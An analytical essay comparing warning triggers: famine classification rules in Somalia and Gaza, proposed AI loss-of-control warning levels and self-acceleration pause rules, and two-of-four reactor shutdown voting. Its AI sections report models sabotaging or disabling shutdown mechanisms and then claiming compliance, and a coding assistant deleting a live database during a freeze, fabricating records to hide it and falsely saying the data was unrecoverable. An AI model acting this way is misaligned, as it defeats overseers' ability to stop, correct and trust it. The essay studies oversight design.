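| Measure | Normally required for solid evidence | Also accepted for reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Reliable household data | Inference from at least four pieces of indirect evidence, using at least two approved methods |
| Malnutrition | Weight-for-height data, with a threshold of 30% | Upper-arm measurements, with a threshold of 15% |
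| Deaths | Representative household surveys | Hospital records, community monitoring or death registers |

For malnutrition and deaths, analysts can also use surveys of similar areas, from the past six months, or from the same season in similar earlier years. Besides the evidence on the three measures, they need four other pieces of at least somewhat reliable evidence, two of them from the current season. If they can't meet even these requirements, the Famine Review Committee can still approve the classification based on the evidence as a whole.

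The manual has separate advice for places that aid workers can't enter. Analysts can, for example, count graves or measure people who have just fled, taking into account how long they traveled.

The manual calls for immediate large-scale action in both classes, even though the evidence is weaker in one. When the evidence is only reasonable, it also calls for urgent data collection. FEWS NET, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, likewise treats both classes as equally severe.

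### Somalia in 2011

The reasonable-evidence class didn't exist in 2011, when drought and conflict brought famine to southern Somalia. In August 2010, early warning systems forecast a likely emergency, according to Oxfam's *Lessons learned can help prevent future disasters and save lives*. Eleven months later, on July 20, 2011, the UN declared famine in two regions, southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle (UNPOS, 2011). It declared famine in more regions over the next two months.

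Researchers surveyed 16 places in southern Somalia that July. Malnutrition was above its famine threshold in 11 of them, but the death rate was above its own threshold in only five. At least six places therefore had famine levels of malnutrition without meeting the full rule.

Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, later estimated that the crisis caused 258,000 deaths beyond the normal number between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 among children under five. They combined about 200 surveys with a statistical model that filled in the places and months the surveys didn't cover. Other assumptions about the normal death rate gave totals as low as 143,000.

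About 120,000 people, nearly half of the main estimate of the death toll, had died before the UN declared a famine, according to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* puts the peak at about 30,000 extra deaths a month between May and August 2011, so the UN declared the famine when the peak was more than half over.

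A rough calculation shows how so many people could die while the death rate stayed below the threshold of 2 per 10,000 a day. Checchi and Robinson's figures imply a population of about 5.6 million and a normal death rate of 0.5 to 0.8 per 10,000 a day. If the rate had risen from 0.65 to 1.9 across the whole area, about 21,000 extra people would have died every month without the area as a whole reaching the threshold. The IPC classifies smaller areas, so some would have passed the threshold sooner. But Checchi and Robinson also found extra deaths in areas where nobody declared a famine.

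A faster rule might not have saved most of these people. Checchi and Robinson concluded that the warning systems had detected the crisis in time, but that fighting and restrictions on aid agencies severely limited the response.

### Gaza in August 2025

On August 22, 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) concluded with reasonable evidence that a famine was occurring in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It projected that famine would spread to the Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis governorates by the end of September.

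| Measure | Gaza Governorate | Deir al-Balah | Khan Younis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households reporting very severe hunger in July (threshold 20%) | 36% | 33% | 22% |
| Children malnourished by arm measurement (threshold 15%) | Above 15%, doubling about every 4 weeks | 9%, doubling about every 6 weeks | Below 15%, heading for 19% by the end of September |
| Death rate (threshold 2 per 10,000 a day) | Inferred to be above | Judged to be below | Judged to be below |
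| Classification on August 15 | Famine | Emergency (Phase 4) | Emergency (Phase 4) |

All three governorates passed the hunger threshold, but only one passed the other two thresholds. A rule that required any one of the three measures would have classified all three governorates as in famine at once.

The hunger figures came from telephone interviews. Nobody had been able to carry out a population survey of malnutrition, so the committee used measurements of children's arms from clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programs. It thought these probably understated malnutrition, because many of the children were already receiving nutritional products.

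Israel's government rejected the finding, complaining that the IPC had halved the malnutrition threshold and ignored the death rate. The Washington Free Beacon's *UN-Backed Famine Watchdog Quietly Changed Standards* had already raised the objection about the threshold in response to a July IPC alert that put malnutrition in Gaza City at 16.5% by arm measurement. It pointed out that the IPC's fact sheet doesn't mention arm measurements, and that the manual requires other data for an official famine classification.

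Both observations are accurate, but the 15% threshold was already in the IPC's 2021 manual, for the class that the committee used for Gaza. To explain why 15% was suitable, the committee cited earlier surveys across the Middle East, in which the median malnutrition rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm measurement. At that ratio, 16.5% by arm measurement corresponds to about 31% by weight for height, just above the usual threshold of 30%.

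That is a narrow margin, and the true ratio in Gaza could have been different. But malnutrition was doubling every four weeks, so a 10% error in the ratio would change the date of crossing the threshold by only about four days.

The objection about deaths is stronger. The committee considered deaths but had no direct evidence of how many people malnutrition was killing. Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation by August 15, and the recent average was six a day across the whole Gaza Strip. Axios' *Famine in Gaza confirmed by hunger monitor for first time* (2025) reported that Israel's plan to occupy Gaza City would probably displace more than 800,000 people. For a population of 800,000, the famine threshold is 160 deaths a day.

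Unlike the ministry's figure, the threshold also covers malnourished people who die of disease, and the committee argued that the ministry was missing most of the relevant deaths. Many people died at home, and doctors reported patients dying of wounds that malnutrition had kept from healing. The recorded deaths were still not enough to establish the death rate, so the committee had to rely on expert judgment.

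That judgment was reasonable, but it wasn't an independent third signal. The committee inferred the rise in deaths partly from the rise in malnutrition, so an error in the arm measurements would have affected two of the three measures. The 0.4% false-alarm rate in the earlier table depends on the experts' errors being independent. Shared errors like this one would raise it.

The committee still left North Gaza, one of the worst areas, unclassified. It thought conditions there were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it had too little evidence about the people there. Its earlier report on Pibor in South Sudan (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2020) also left eastern areas unclassified while finding a likely famine in the west. Anyone who reads "not classified" as "not a famine" could send aid to the wrong place.

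The three thresholds remain in place after the dispute over Gaza. Action Against Hunger's *What is famine* listed official famines in the Palestinian territories and two regions of Sudan as of November 2025. But Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports a proposal from researchers to stop using the same death-rate threshold everywhere, because the current one suits rural Africa better than cities and middle-income countries. A rate of 2 deaths per 10,000 was 2.5 to 4 times the normal rate in southern Somalia, but it would be 10 times the normal rate in a healthier population where that rate is 0.2. The researchers suggest using earlier signs, such as falling birth weights, to set new thresholds.

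### Whether lower phases bring earlier help

The IPC has several warnings that don't require all three thresholds:

- Phase 4 (Emergency) already calls for urgent action to save lives.
- Analysts can report that some households are in "catastrophe", the household version of Phase 5, even if the area isn't in famine.
- They can project a famine as the most likely outcome over the coming months.
- They can also report a "risk of famine", which means that a famine is a realistic worst case but not the most likely one.

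In 2011 the warnings did little to speed up the response. Global Issues counts 16 early warnings before the famine declaration. Oxfam blames a six-month delay on a culture of risk aversion, and says many donors wanted proof of a catastrophe before acting to prevent one. The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia accepted that "we could have done more before famine was declared" (UN News, *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, 2013).

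Better measurements wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* found that delays continued even as warning systems became more sophisticated and reliable.

Gaza had early warnings too. In May 2025 the IPC projected that 22% of the population would face catastrophic hunger, and it issued an alert in July. Yet aid kitchens' peak output fell from 828,000 cooked meals in early May to 324,000 in the first half of August. More warnings would not have fixed the shortages of fuel and supplies or the limits on where aid workers could go.

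There is some evidence that the lower phases matter. *The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026) notes that the IPC does most of its analyses outside famines and that these analyses guide considerable aid. This shows that they influence where aid goes, but not that it arrives sooner.

Successful early action is also hard to recognize afterward. A World Peace Foundation table (2025) lists reviews that ended in a famine projection for Somalia in 2017 and a finding of famine risk there in 2022. The IPC's October 2024 list of confirmed famines has none in Somalia after 2011. Aid may have prevented famine, or the danger may have been smaller than analysts feared.

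An October 2026 alert on Sudan, published on the Food Security Portal, described sharp rises in children's admissions for severe malnutrition in Darfur. Some of these rises were in areas that analysts had identified in May as at risk of famine. Aid agencies therefore had about five months to act between the first warning and the alert, but this doesn't show that they used the time.

### Designing for missing data

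An all-of trigger's procedure for missing data needs to name acceptable substitutes, set a threshold for each, and identify who makes the final judgment. It should also be easy to find. The IPC published its 15% threshold four years before the Gaza finding but left it out of the fact sheet that most readers would see, which made the accusation that it had changed the rules more convincing.

The trigger also needs weaker stages below it, each with a response agreed on beforehand. Otherwise donors or officials can treat the early stages as a reason to wait for the last one, as many donors did in 2011.

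Missing data could be a bigger problem for AI triggers than for famine classification. In Gaza, the committee could use telephone interviews, clinic screenings and hospital records when surveys were impossible. Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires both fast progress and AI as a plausible cause, and most of the evidence on both is inside the company. If an outside regulator used the same two conditions without a procedure for missing data, a company could keep the trigger from firing by withholding evidence on either one.

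## Proposed AI warning levels that look for several converging signs

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), proposes warning levels for loss of control. These levels are the nearest AI equivalent to the published scale that famine analysts use. Loss of control means that an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorized limits that its operator can't prevent, contain or undo the results.

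Loss of control is a different event from self-acceleration, but the two are connected. When a company hands its research to AI, people see less of how new models are made, and they have less time to notice a problem as the research speeds up. The scale also specifies how many signs must appear together, which most AI thresholds don't.

### The institute's warning levels

The method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, US analysts decided in advance what would suggest a coming attack, such as a buildup of troops or equipment, and then watched for it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a behavior worth watching for an indicator, and documented evidence of it an indication. An indicator is therefore a signal, and an indication means that the signal has fired. They list seven indicators:

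- Scheming: secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- Deception: creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving out key information.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the operator allowed.
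- Goal misgeneralization: competently pursuing the wrong goal, in a way that training didn't reveal.
- Model and behavior drift: gradually becoming less safe or truthful after release. Recursive self-improvement comes under this heading, as a future scenario.

The levels run from 0 to 5. In the table, "production" means real use, as opposed to research.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
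| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests; and/or indicators appear in adversarial tests or studies but not in production |
| 2, medium | Several research findings that converge on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or behavior that appears in production but remains sporadic |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with consistent patterns across deployments or uses; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or once-sporadic signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
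| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

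The scale uses convergence in two senses. Level 2 requires several studies to find the same indicator, which protects against one faulty study. Levels 3 and 4 require two and three of the seven indicators, respectively, to appear in the same system, context or case.

The warning level also depends on the source of the evidence. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That result belongs at Level 1 because it is a single research finding about one indicator, whereas one minor incident at a real company is enough for Level 2. Real incidents deserve extra weight because researchers often build their tests to provoke bad behavior. But a laboratory is also the best place to catch the behavior early, and a count of 79 in 100 runs is far more precise than the term "isolated".

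Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave much of the rest to judgment. They give no numbers for "multiple", "sporadic" or "widespread". They also join most conditions with "and/or". Read literally, this makes any one condition enough, so a scale meant to look for converging signs consists largely of rules that a single sign can satisfy.

### One incident, three possible levels

A 2025 incident shows how much room this leaves. An AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to touch anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and falsely told people they couldn't restore the data.

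Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the incident as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also link this kind of behavior to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3.

Whether the incident reaches Level 4 depends on how you read the semicolons in the definition. If any one condition is enough, the incident qualifies on three counts, because it showed three indicators in a single case, involved concealment and caused measurable harm. If the first four conditions must all hold, it doesn't qualify, because such incidents weren't widespread. "Severe" seems far too high a rating for one deleted database, so the stricter reading is probably intended.

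The count of three is also misleading because all three indicators come from one cover-up. Hiding an error is deception by definition, is listed under self-preservation, and looks like scheming if the system also appears to be cooperating.

Laboratory evidence can skip levels as well. Some of the models that Palisade tested disabled the shutdown script and then claimed to have complied. Self-preservation and deception in the same system meet the two-indicator condition for Level 3, and that condition doesn't mention production. The web summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* omits the condition, so someone who relied on the summary could put the same experiment at Level 1.

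Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they report that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and production, which rules out Levels 0 and 1. They leave specific responses to later publications, so nobody can yet judge the consequences of a false alarm or, therefore, whether two or three indicators is the right number.

### Which kinds of self-improvement need stronger safeguards

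The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) turned directly to self-improvement in August 2026, when *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* announced an initial grant of $875,000 for a project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The announcement acknowledged that there were "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

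On the project page for its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) promises risk thresholds that people can act on and procedures for escalating a warning. IST expects self-improvement to build up gradually across models, tools and the systems that connect agents, so no single breakthrough would mark its start.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, the project's lead, Jackson, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

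Counting signs can miss differences in configuration. Suppose two companies use the same model to write training code, have identical capability scores, and spend the same share of computing power on agents. At the first, a person approves every training run, while at the second, the model starts the runs itself and each new model takes over from the last. Only the second company has closed the loop, so a trigger could require fewer signs at a company where nobody approves the runs.

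Real companies may fall somewhere between these two. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. People keep more control if they choose each experiment than if they approve a month of them at once.

### Davidson's two warning signs

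Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a rule for self-acceleration itself. The danger to detect is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. Software progress means better algorithms, data, prompts and tools, without counting extra chips. The company should pause development, unless it already has strong protections, if it sees either of these signs:

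- Speed: it has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the reason.
- Ability: AI can do so many research tasks on its own that it might soon make software progress three times as fast.

The two signs form an any-of rule, but the speed sign has two conditions that must both hold. Davidson lets strong evidence on one condition make up for weaker evidence on the other. If AI is a highly likely cause rather than just a plausible one, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. The required pace is still double, but the company needs a record of only six months instead of 18. The longer record is meant to rule out a lucky streak, which strong evidence about the cause already makes much less likely.

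For the ability sign, Davidson suggests testing AI on ten research tasks. A company might argue that a model that can't do five of them won't speed up progress significantly. Davidson offers this five-of-ten rule as an example and doesn't name the tasks. The rule is meant to clear weak models, so passing five tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A company that doubts the result can keep development paused while a few employees try the model in a controlled trial. If it then decides to continue, it should review that decision every month for six months.

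Davidson's speed sign would appear well before AI progress reached Anthropic's acceleration threshold. In the earlier example of a normal year at Anthropic, doubling software progress alone makes the overall pace only 1.5 times as fast. Software progress would have to triple to double the overall pace. Anthropic's threshold is therefore roughly the level that Davidson considers dangerous, although the two use different historical baselines.

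### A test for international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a rule for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, but assessors don't count how many an incident meets. They take the incident through a series of gates, and the main route to escalation is:

AI was a cause AND [an override applies OR (harm is severe AND containing it needs international coordination)]

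The overrides are theft of a model, a developer's loss of control over its model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm. The precedent is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report however few cases they have. Incidents that don't escalate, such as near misses, can still lead to a weaker "alert".

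Assessors also group incidents that share a root cause and happen within a set period, then judge each group as a whole. This stops them from treating every report of the same flaw as a new sign, and it lets them count the combined severity of small harms. For example, the Grok chatbot's image generator was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at its peak. One image might rate a 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole pattern at 4 or 5.

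Gomez and colleagues tried the rule on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The test showed that the rule has no way to add up harm across categories. The deepfakes, and a set of cases in which chatbots may have harmed users' mental health, each scored 3 in several categories but didn't reach 4 in any under the severity scale's numerical descriptions of each level. Both are still listed as escalated, so the assessors seem to have used judgment that the written scale doesn't capture.

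Self-acceleration poses a harder problem because there may be no incident to assess. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for ongoing harms with no clear beginning or end. A warning system that counts such a condition as a trigger will sound constantly, and one that excludes it will never respond to it. They suggest responding to abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. That would suit self-acceleration, because AI's share of research can rise every month without a single event that a company would have to report.

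### Turning the seven indicators into a count

IST's list can be rewritten as an explicit *k*-of-*n* rule. For example, a regulator could order an outside review of a company if an accredited evaluator finds at least three of the seven indicators in the company's deployed systems within 12 months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues specify almost none of these details.

They come closest on the value of *k*, since they use two indicators for Level 3 and three for Level 4. But the indicators must appear in the same system or case, and a regulator might want to count them across everything a company runs.

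The regulator also has to decide whether near-duplicates count separately. Suppose scheming, deception and self-preservation always fire together, because one cover-up sets off all three. With the error rates from the earlier worked example (10% false alarms and 80% detection for each signal), and with everything else independent, the results are:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|
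| Three of seven, counting the duplicates separately | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Three of five, after merging the duplicates | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Two of five, after merging the duplicates | 8.1% | 0.7% |

If overlapping indicators count separately, one false report of a cover-up is enough to start a review. Merging them and requiring two signs leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed warnings. But someone still has to decide which indicators overlap, and deception doesn't always involve self-preservation.

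A rule's reliability also depends on how long each sign counts. Suppose all seven indicators are independent and each has a 10% chance of a false report every year. If the count restarts each January, a three-of-seven rule has a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. If signs never expire, the chance is 60%. But a short window can miss a real problem whose signs emerge slowly. IST's evidence of deception includes a test of GPT-4 that became public in 2023 and the deleted database from 2025, which would never be counted together in a 12-month window.

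Finally, someone has to certify that a sign has appeared. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers usually see a hazard first and have the least incentive to report it. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's study of its research speedup and says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the evaluator and giving it a legal right to the evidence.

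Experts broadly support outside checks. In the fall of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper published by the University of Oxford. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average rating, 1.56. Accredited third parties scored 1.28 as the ones who should check whether a system has crossed a threshold, compared with 0.89 for state bodies and 0.79 for the companies themselves.

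### Fixed count or expert judgment

The cover-up is a good argument for letting experts decide how to combine the signs. A mechanical count would treat its three signs as separate, but a panel would see that they came from one act. Experts can also respond to a sign that nobody thought to list. Any list written today will have gaps if, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues, we don't have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement.

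Publishing the number of signs that triggers a warning also gives companies a number to stay below. If that number is three, a company that knows it shows two has a strong motive to dispute the third or stop looking for it. The experts in the Oxford survey agreed, with an average score of 1.20, that thresholds are vulnerable to this kind of distortion.

The surveyed experts were less sure about automatic rules. None of the survey's 13 questions asked how to combine signals, but one statement proposed a strict decision rule for risk thresholds, for example that a system above the threshold may not be deployed. It averaged 0.00, mainly because respondents thought current estimates of risk were unreliable. Yet pausing development when a model crosses a "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, averaged 1.27. The experts apparently objected more to automatic rules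 based on poor measurements than to automatic rules in general, and most measurements of self-acceleration are still poor.

One argument against relying on judgment is that the people exercising it may have conflicts of interest. In the survey, the statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest average score, 1.54, and the worry that companies will downplay risks scored 1.44. Relying on judgment can also delay a decision indefinitely, because there is always another plausible reading of the evidence. Conitzer's point also weighs against relying on experts, since people without a clear framework have little basis for judging which combinations of signs are dangerous.

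By contrast, the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a single threshold. A company would halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This rule is clear, but it leaves room for dispute over the measurement. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times the longest horizon METR could reliably measure in May 2026, before it added longer tasks. Even a perfect measurement of the horizon wouldn't show whether research had sped up.

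A better arrangement is for a fixed rule to start the response and for experts to decide how it ends. Davidson's proposal already does this for one sign, the speed of progress. Under it, a company that makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months should pause at least temporarily, even before anyone knows whether AI is the cause. Experts then determine the cause and whether progress is likely to slow down again. A long argument about the evidence would therefore prolong the pause, whereas it delays the response under most of the companies' current rules.

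Companies would resist a pause on those terms because competitors could overtake them during the argument, but they would find an outside review much easier to accept. Under the three-of-seven rule, three certified signs would start a review automatically, and a panel could close it quickly if all three came from the same cover-up. The panel should also be able to open a review with fewer than three signs, in case the most worrying sign isn't on the list.

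## Nuclear reactor shutdown by two-out-of-four voting

Nuclear power plants use a fixed rule to start a response first and investigate the cause afterward. A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as power, pressure and water level. When one of them passes its limit, the system drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. Several instruments measure each quantity and vote on whether it has passed its limit, and a vote to shut down on any one quantity is enough.

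### How the votes combine

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes the version of two-out-of-four voting used in reactors built by Combustion Engineering. Four channels each have their own sensors and compare every reading with its limit. Six circuits each check one of the six possible pairs of channels. If both channels' readings of the same quantity are past the limit, the circuit cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall.

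The manual lists ten conditions that can cause a shutdown, each with its own vote. The rule is therefore:

(2 of 4 channels read power too high) OR (2 of 4 read pressure too high) OR (2 of 4 read water level too low) OR …

In the manual's example, a steam generator slowly leaks steam into the building around the reactor. Channel A detects high pressure in the building, then channel C detects low pressure in the steam generator. Two channels have now fired, but for different quantities, so the reactor keeps running. It shuts down only when channel D also detects low pressure in the steam generator.

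Plants keep the votes separate because they have many instruments, and two of them will sometimes be wrong at once. Ignoring the first two readings may still seem wasteful, since one leak explains both.

To put numbers on this, suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond when it should and a 1% chance of firing when it shouldn't, and that channels fail independently. The *k*-of-*n* arithmetic from the earlier example gives these results for one quantity:

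| Channels needed | Missed shutdown | Spurious shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| Two of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |
| Three of four | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in a million |
| Four of four | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Two-of-four voting misses a real emergency only if at least three channels fail to detect it, and causes a spurious shutdown only if at least two channels give false alarms. With three-of-four voting, two missed detections are enough to miss an emergency, and a spurious shutdown takes three false alarms. Engineers choose two-of-four because a missed shutdown could melt the core, while a spurious one mostly means lost electricity generation.

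With ten quantities, each voted on separately, a spurious shutdown occurs about 0.6% of the time. If any two of the forty readings could shut down the reactor, the figure would be 6%. Voting within each quantity therefore prevents nine-tenths of the spurious shutdowns, but it sometimes delays a shutdown until a second reading of the same quantity crosses its limit, as in the leak.

### When a channel is out for testing

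Technicians have to test the channels while the reactor runs, so the rule must specify how to treat an unavailable channel. It could count the channel as having fired, count it as not having fired, or leave it out of the vote.

| One channel out, counted as | Remaining rule | Missed shutdown | Spurious shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | One of three | 1 in a million | 3.0% |
| Silent | Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
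| Absent, with two votes still needed | Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

A silent channel and an absent one have the same effect under this rule, but not under every rule. If a rule requires every channel to vote for shutdown, a silent channel blocks the shutdown, while an absent one leaves a three-out-of-three vote. The difference also matters if two channels are out and the rule requires votes from half of the available channels. Counting those two as absent lowers the requirement to one vote, which causes spurious shutdowns 2% of the time. Counting them as silent keeps it at two votes, which misses 2% of emergencies.

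According to the NRC manual, the fourth channel is there largely because of testing. A three-channel system with a two-of-three vote works well except during tests, when technicians put one channel in its fired state and a single false reading from either of the others shuts down the plant. With four channels, they can bypass the one being tested and still have a two-of-three vote.

Bypassing is safe only if it is rare and brief. NRC's *Reliability Study* of Combustion Engineering reactors assumes three hours of testing per channel each month, so one of the four channels is bypassed about 1.6% of the time. In the 1% example, these periods account for more than half of all missed shutdowns and raise the overall rate from 4 to about 9 in a million. Plants therefore restrict bypasses. Technicians need a key to bypass a channel, only one key is available for each type of shutdown, and the operating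 rules forbid bypassing a second channel for the same quantity.

The same system leaves a channel out of the vote when its loss is planned, but counts an unplanned loss toward shutdown. If a power supply to channel A's circuits fails, the affected circuits behave as if channel A had fired, and one more vote from B, C or D shuts down the reactor. If the whole protection system loses power, the rods drop. This is sensible because when equipment fails unexpectedly, nobody can be sure what else has gone wrong.

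### Common-cause failure

All these figures assume that components fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components at once, which can make extra copies almost useless.

The best-known case happened at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. On February 22, 1983, the reactor was starting up when the water in a steam generator ran low. The protection system correctly signaled a shutdown. Either of two breakers could have cut power to the control rods, but both stuck, and operators shut down the reactor by hand about three seconds later. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators concentrated on the manual shutdown and missed the breaker failure. The plant started up again, and three days later both breakers stuck again. Operators took 25 seconds to shut down the reactor that time.

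NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual shutdown worked because it also used a second mechanism for opening the breakers, which the automatic system didn't use at the time.

The NRC analysis also shows how engineers allow for a shared cause. It normally assigns the first breaker a 0.15% chance of failing, but if the first has failed, it assigns the second a 19% chance. Both therefore fail in about 280 of every million attempts, compared with about two if the breakers were independent. One failure is evidence that something is wrong with both. Such a failure occurred on January 6 at the neighboring reactor, Salem 2, when one of the two breaker trains failed. The later analysis in NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072* included the possibility that the other train would fail for the same reason.

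The reliability study applies this method to a whole protection system, using about 2,400 records from 1984 to 1998. The system never failed completely in 612 unplanned shutdowns, but that is too few shutdowns to estimate how often such a rare failure occurs. The study instead estimates how often each part fails and how often several identical parts fail together, then combines these estimates.

The study estimates that each device that compares readings with limits has a 5 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. If the devices failed independently, three of the four would fail together about once in two billion demands. The study's estimate for shared failures is 7 in a million, about 14,000 times as high. If the ratio of shared to single failures were the same in the 1% example, missed shutdowns would rise from 4 to about 150 in a million.

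NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* puts the failure rate of the whole system at 6.5 to 7.5 per million demands, assuming operators don't intervene. About 99% of that rate comes from common-cause failures, most of which result from ordinary wear or parts drifting out of specification.

The channels account for only 10% to 12% of the estimated failures, while the relays and breakers that carry out the decision account for about three-quarters. So even a perfect vote would make the reactor only slightly safer. At Salem, too, the vote was right but the response to it failed.

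After Salem, the NRC required plants to review every unplanned shutdown before restarting and to test each way of opening the breakers separately. It also required plants of some designs, including Salem's, to trigger the second mechanism automatically. Later rules required a separate backup. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, four additional pressure instruments have their own two-of-four vote and cut power to the rods at a different point.

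Using different equipment doesn't remove every shared cause of failure. At a meeting of NRC advisers, W. Kerr pointed out that poor maintenance and management had caused the Salem failure, and asked how a different backup system would fix that. His objection is fair, because the same poor maintenance could disable both systems. Still, parts that wear out in different ways are less likely to fail at the same time.

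Software makes the problem harder because identical programs can all fail the first time they receive the same unexpected input, whereas worn parts usually give some warning. One newer design, described in NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2011), handles different quantities on separate controllers and keeps a non-digital backup. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) concludes that existing records can't yet support the kind of failure-rate estimates for digital systems that engineers routinely make for older hardware. It cites an earlier review in which 18 of 97 digital events were potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

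### Repeated measurements in an AI trigger

An AI trigger could copy the two layers. Several evaluators would separately measure capability and vote on whether it had passed its threshold, and other groups would do the same for research speedup and for the share of computing power going to agents. A positive result in any one of the three votes could then fire the trigger.

Suppose each measurement has the error rates from the earlier AI example, 10% false alarms and 20% misses. These measurements are much less reliable than reactor channels, so a two-of-four vote on each signal would give 15% false alarms overall. The table uses a three-of-four vote instead. In the last row, the four measurements of a signal are either all right or all wrong in half of reviews, and their errors are independent in the rest.

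| Measurements of each signal | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Three of four, independent errors | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Three of four, errors shared half the time | 14.8% | 0.7% |

If errors are independent, voting makes an any-of trigger precise enough for fairly demanding responses. But shared errors bring back most of the false alarms. Four evaluators who use the same leaked test questions will all get the same inflated score, much as two breakers that had received the same maintenance both stuck. The evaluators would therefore need different tasks, and preferably different methods. Repeating a measurement also doesn't help when the reading is accurate but misleading, such as when progress doubles because of extra chips.

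Reactors also keep the measurements for protection separate from the ones for daily operation. In the Combustion Engineering design, the protection system has its own sensors, so a fault in the controls can't stop it from detecting a problem. AI companies use test scores to guide development, which gives them many chances to improve the score without improving the model much. A trigger would be more reliable if its tests were private and the company never used them in development.

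The reactor's treatment of missing channels would also suit an AI warning. If an evaluator needs a few weeks to replace outdated tasks, the trigger could count that measurement as absent for a fixed period, with only one such gap allowed at a time. If a company withholds its data on agent share, the trigger could count that signal as fired. In the earlier two-of-three example, counting the signal as fired rather than absent cuts missed warnings from 36% to 4% but raises false alarms from 1% to 19%. The company can reduce the false alarms by disclosing the data.

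Reactors also have a milder response at a lower threshold. When two channels show power at 104.5% of its normal maximum, the system stops operators from withdrawing control rods, so they can't use the rods to raise power further. The reactor shuts down at 106.5%. The AI equivalent might be a ban on starting larger training runs while existing work continues. This would fill some of the gap in OpenAI's framework between extra security and a full halt.

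The reactor's power limit can move. During startup it sits about 10 percentage points above the current power, and operators have to raise it by hand as power rises. It falls automatically when power falls, and it can never go above 106.5%. AI companies could likewise adjust their alert thresholds as models improve, as Google DeepMind already can, but with a published ceiling on how high the thresholds can go.

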